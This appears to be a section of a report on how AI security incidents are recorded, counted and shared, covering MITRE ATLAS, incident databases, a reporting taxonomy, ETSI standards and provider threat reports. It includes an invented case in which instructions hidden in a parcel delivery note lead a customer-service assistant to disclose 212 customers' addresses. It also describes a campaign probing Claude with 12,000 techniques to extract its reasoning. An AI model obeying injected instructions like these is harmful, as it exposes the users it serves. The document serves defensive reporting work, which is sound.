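ATLAS is a catalogue of techniques for attacking AI, run by MITRE, the non-profit behind the CVE list. *Threat Informed Defense to Secure AI* (Colter, Bendelac and colleagues, 2024) reports that some of its case studies describe realistic tests by security teams rather than real attacks. The count of 31 case studies may also be out of date, since *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) reports more than 20 new ones from the latest phase of work alone.

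The case studies are few but detailed. One covers ShadowRay, an attack campaign against Ray, which companies use to run AI workloads on many computers. Ray let anyone who could reach it submit jobs without authorisation. Security scanners did not look for this because people disagreed about whether it was a flaw or a feature. Unknown attackers exploited it for seven months to steal data and mine cryptocurrency. Colter and colleagues cite an estimate that the hijacked machines and computing time were worth almost $1 billion.

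### Why the counts are not attack rates

The number of entries in a news-based database depends on much more than the number of attacks:

entries = attacks × share noticed × share made public × share collected

Suppose attackers hijack 1,000 public chatbots and carry out 100,000 injections against private assistants. If 5 per cent of the hijackings reach the news and then a database, but only 0.01 per cent of the injections reach the database, it will contain 50 hijackings and 10 injections. A reader who trusted these counts would think hijackings were five times as common as injections, when injections were 100 times as common.

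The share of incidents a database collects depends on how its maintainers work. The OECD's monitor is mostly automated and added about 330 reports a month in 2025, according to Anti-Corruption Report's *From CEO Deepfakes to AI Slop, AI Incident Tracking Ramps Up*. The AI Incident Database relies on people to submit incidents and on editors to review every submission. When Agarwal and Nene examined it in May 2024, four named contributors had submitted about half of its 657 incidents. The most active had submitted 149, so without that person the total could have been almost a quarter lower. The most common sources were American and British news outlets, led by The Guardian.

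The database has more than doubled in size since then. Attacks may well have increased, but wider use of AI, more press interest and more editing time would also have added entries. Most of the collections include accidents and unethical uses as well as attacks, so their totals do not measure the number of attacks.

Combining databases is hard and does not solve this. Agarwal and Nene found only six data fields common to the AI Incident Database and a similar collection, AIAAIC. Anyone merging the two would struggle to remove duplicates, let alone compare causes.

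### The fields of a security report

Bieringer and colleagues designed their taxonomy to make reports comparable. They began in mid-2024 by asking twelve specialists what a report should contain, then revised the list as they tried it on real cases. The taxonomy uses separate records for vulnerabilities and incidents and links them with identifiers. If attackers exploit one weakness at 40 companies, all 40 incident records can link to one vulnerability record, so a correction to that record applies to all of them.

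Both records begin with an identifier, the reporter's name and organisation, and a date. The reporter can remain anonymous. The vulnerability record then describes the system:

- the model's type, its exact version and, if possible, its weights
- the use its provider intended
- the origin of its data, weights and code
- the hardware and, for a generative model, the system prompt
- the method of attack, and whether it targeted the model alone or the wider system

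The origins matter because a flaw in a shared component affects everyone who uses it. The incident record covers a single event. It includes whether the AI was interacting with the physical world, what stage of its life cycle the system had reached, and whether anyone was using it for something unintended. It also covers who had access to each component, which defences and fail-safes were in place, and whether someone caused the incident on purpose. The final fields cover broken rules, harm, the effect on confidentiality, integrity or availability, and whether other systems might be affected.

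Three of the researchers independently tagged five incidents to test whether different people would fill in the form the same way. They measured agreement with the Jaccard index, which divides the number of tags the coders shared by the number of different tags they used in total. The average was 0.71, which is the score two coders get if they agree on five tags and each add one of their own, and the range was 0.65 to 0.78. The coders disagreed most about harm, where two of them had less background, and about whether an incident could affect other systems. Five incidents is a very small sample, and people who had not designed the form would probably agree less.

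ChatGPT's agreement with the human coders was only about 0.55, or roughly five shared tags out of nine. Bieringer and colleagues do not explain why. One plausible reason is that news articles seldom mention a model's version, permissions or defences, and a language model may guess where a person would leave the field blank. The researchers also don't say which version of ChatGPT they used, and newer models may do better. They recommend using language models only to assist human coders, and filling in technical fields automatically from the documentation that developers publish with a model.

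### A sample report

In an invented case, a parcel company's customer-service assistant reads the delivery notes that customers write. Someone hides instructions in a note, and the assistant reveals other customers' addresses.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| **Vulnerability V-017** | Linked to incident I-052 |
| Model type and version | Generative language model; version recorded in the company's log |
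| Model weights | Held by the provider |
| Intended use | Answering questions about parcels |
| Data, weights and code | Company help pages; provider's model without further training; order-lookup connector, version 4.2 |
| Hardware | Provider's servers; no known role |
| System prompt | Withheld; available to the provider |
| Attack | Prompt injection through the delivery-note field |
| Model alone? | No; the connector could open any customer's order |
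| **Incident I-052** | Linked to vulnerability V-017 |
| Reporter | Anonymous parcel company |
| Date | 3 to 5 March 2026 |
| Physical setting | No |
| Stage | Operation and monitoring |
| Actual use | As intended |
| Access | Attacker had an ordinary customer account and could write delivery notes |
| Defences | Provider's injection filter; did not flag the note |
| Fail-safes | Staff approve refunds; no check on order lookups |
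| Attacker's intent | Yes; the note asked for other customers' addresses |
| Rules broken | Possibly the GDPR; regulator notified |
| Harm | 212 customers' names and addresses disclosed |
| Security impact | Confidentiality |
| Could it affect others? | Probably any assistant that uses the connector with the same permissions |
| Comments | Addresses appeared in 14 of 100 replays with the note and in none of 100 without it |

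Another company could act on this report without knowing who wrote it, by checking whether it uses the same connector and limiting each lookup to the customer who is asking. The entry about the model matters less, since a different model might have followed the same instructions.

The form has no field for how or when the company noticed the attack, so a researcher who wanted to know whether customers, staff or software catch most injections would have to search the comments. The form also has no field for the attacker's identity, which Bieringer and colleagues leave to future work.

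Some early reviewers called the form bureaucratic because it has fields for information that a reporter may not know or want to reveal. A small deployer might be able to complete only half of it. Bieringer and colleagues accept partial reports but have not yet decided which fields should be required.

### The ETSI standard

According to Bieringer and colleagues, ETSI, a European standards body, selected the taxonomy in late 2025 as the basis for a reporting standard. But the two parts ETSI published in March 2026 have a different origin. *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); AI Incident Reporting; Part 1* (ETSI, 2026) defines a directory format that organisations can use to find each other's databases and specifications. Anyone can host a copy of the directory, so no central body has to approve new entries. *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); AI Incident Reporting; Part 2* (ETSI,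 2026) defines a general incident report, based mainly on an OECD framework.

The general report has 30 fields, of which eight are compulsory: the format's version, a title, a description, the AI system's role, the submitter's details, a link to supporting material, the severity and the type of harm. The parcel company could complete all eight without mentioning the connector. The options for the AI system's role include "direct cause" and "human error" but not a system that someone attacked, although the reporter can write that in. The submitter's details are supposed to include a name, address and email, which may deter the companies most worried about their reputation. The machine-readable template has missing commas and other errors, so a program would reject it as printed.

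*When it comes to AI incidents, safety and security are not the same*, an article on the OECD's AI website, explains why a general incident report is not enough for security teams. Before publishing a weakness, they need to know how easily attackers could exploit it and how many already know about it, because publishing does little extra damage if attackers know the weakness well. The article recommends adding security fields to the OECD's framework without requiring people who report accidents to give details of an attack.

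ETSI lists a third part, the "Security Container", which is the obvious place for the taxonomy, but no text appears to be public yet. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) is drafting a standard from the same OECD framework, according to NIST's *ISO/IEC 25870*. If the two bodies choose different fields, companies may have to convert reports from one format to the other.

### MITRE's incident-sharing scheme

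A standard format does not give anyone an incentive to report incidents. MITRE's AI Incident Sharing initiative, announced in October 2024 with more than 15 companies, does offer one. Anyone can submit an incident through its website, and MITRE (2024) then considers the submitter's organisation for membership of a trusted group that receives anonymised reports from others. This partly addresses the collective action problem, because a company that never contributes may miss warnings from other companies. But a company could submit a trivial incident to join and then not report its serious ones.

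Reports to MITRE's AI incident sharing initiative cover the affected AI components, the system and its users, the attacker, and how the attack was detected. MITRE based the format on STIX, a standard for exchanging threat information between security tools. In IT Brew's *MITRE debuts AI incident sharing initiative* (2024), MITRE's Christina Liaghati says the form has few required fields so that more people will use it. MITRE removes identifying details to protect submitters' reputations. As a private organisation, it can promise confidentiality, but it cannot stop a regulator from fining the company that submitted the report or a customer from suing it.

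There is no published evidence of how much the scheme is used. In 2025 the Center for Threat-Informed Defense (2025), the MITRE body behind it, made faster sharing of anonymised incidents one of its aims. Cunningham and Dotter's account of that phase of the work lists more than 45 new attack techniques and a first "rapid response" report on an emerging incident, but gives no number of incidents submitted or shared. MITRE may prefer not to publish that number, but a total would not identify anyone, and a large total would help recruit members.

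### Sharing indicators

Companies can also exchange indicators, such as an attacker's network addresses or account details, without writing up a full incident. Sharing indicators is most useful when no single company can see the whole attack. Anthropic found that Zhipu's operators were sending cybersecurity problems to another American company's model and having Claude grade the answers. Anthropic saw mainly the grading, while the other company could have seen the problems but not the grading.

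How much a company shares depends on the recipient. When Anthropic found that Claude was playing most of the characters on a network of fraudulent dating apps, it published several web domains, a network address and two app identifiers. It gave Apple and Google the publishers' identities and details of how the apps evaded review, and told other AI companies how the operators had used their models. The operators were using AI to commit a crime rather than attacking it, but the same approach would suit extraction attacks.

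CISA (2025) issued a playbook for voluntary sharing of AI security information between companies and agencies. In April 2026, White House official Michael Kratsios said the administration would share intelligence on extraction campaigns with American AI companies (Axios, *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets*, 2026). Lawfare called the specific commitments underwhelming. ExecutiveGov reports that the September advisory's call for sharing also covers cloud platforms and API aggregators, which resell access to many models.

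WaterISAC's *China-Based AI Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), a public advisory from a security group for water utilities, is labeled TLP:CLEAR. Under the Traffic Light Protocol, a common system for marking confidentiality, anyone may share a document with this label, while only the original recipients may see one marked TLP:RED. A list of currently hostile accounts would need a stricter label than TLP:CLEAR, because the accounts' operators would abandon them if they saw the list.

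In the United States, the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 lets companies exchange indicators of cyber threats without breaking antitrust law. They must first remove any personal information they know is unrelated to the threat. The Act does not cover conduct that only violates consumer terms of service. A rival that copies a model through ordinary consumer subscriptions might fall under this exception, while one that uses stolen API keys probably would not. Congress let the Act lapse in October 2025 and then revived it with short extensions, so companies can't base a permanent sharing arrangement on it.

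Without that protection, the risk under competition law depends on what companies share and what they do with it. A list of network addresses contains nothing about prices or sales plans. An agreement to refuse the same customers would be riskier, especially since suspects such as Alibaba and Moonshot compete with the providers that would exclude them. Providers can reduce the risk by each deciding independently whether to close an account.

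In the EU, even a network address can be personal data. The GDPR recognises network security as a legitimate reason to process personal data, but only as far as strictly necessary and proportionate. It is therefore easier to justify sharing an address with another provider than sharing a customer's whole conversation.

Anthropic says it shared intelligence with authorities and other companies where appropriate, which suggests that some exchange takes place. No one seems to have published a count of the accounts that companies have closed because of shared indicators, or of how many of those accounts belonged to innocent customers.

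### Threat reports from AI companies

The most detailed public accounts of attacks come from the providers. Anthropic's September report describes one laboratory that sent more than 12,000 requests, each using a different technique, to see which would make Claude reveal its reasoning. Most failed, and the laboratory built a larger campaign around those that worked. Newspapers and the databases that rely on them could not have discovered this.

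Outsiders can check some details in these reports. Security teams can look up the domains from the dating-app case. Anthropic's account of a Russian espionage group that infected hotel guests' devices also matches a method Microsoft described separately in July 2026. Such details make a report more credible, though they do not confirm its other cases.

The reports are much weaker evidence of how common attacks are. Anthropic says its cases are the most notable and novel it has found and "aren't typical misuse". They also include only activity that Anthropic detected, so its statement that it found no malicious cyber activity on its Fable or Mythos models is reassuring only to the extent that its detectors would have caught such activity.

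Even the precise numbers are hard to compare, because Anthropic's total for Alibaba covers three months and its total for DeepSeek covers 14 days. DeepSeek's total is about a twelfth of Alibaba's, but its daily average of 860,000 is more than half of Alibaba's 1.6 million. Anthropic does not say whether those 14 days were typical.

Calculating a base rate from these figures requires Claude's total traffic, which the report does not give. Alibaba's 1.6 million exchanges a day would be 1.6 per cent of traffic if Claude handled 100 million exchanges a day, and 0.16 per cent if it handled a billion. The detector from the invented example about review costs would have a precision of about 94 per cent in the first case and 60 per cent in the second.

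Providers could publish more useful figures without naming a customer or revealing a detection method. They could give the number of confirmed attacks of each kind, the total traffic they screened, and the share of planted test attacks they caught. If a provider confirmed 900 attacks and caught 90 per cent of the planted ones, a reader could estimate that about 1,000 attacks took place. The estimate would be rough, but publishing the same figures every year would at least show whether detected attacks were becoming more common.
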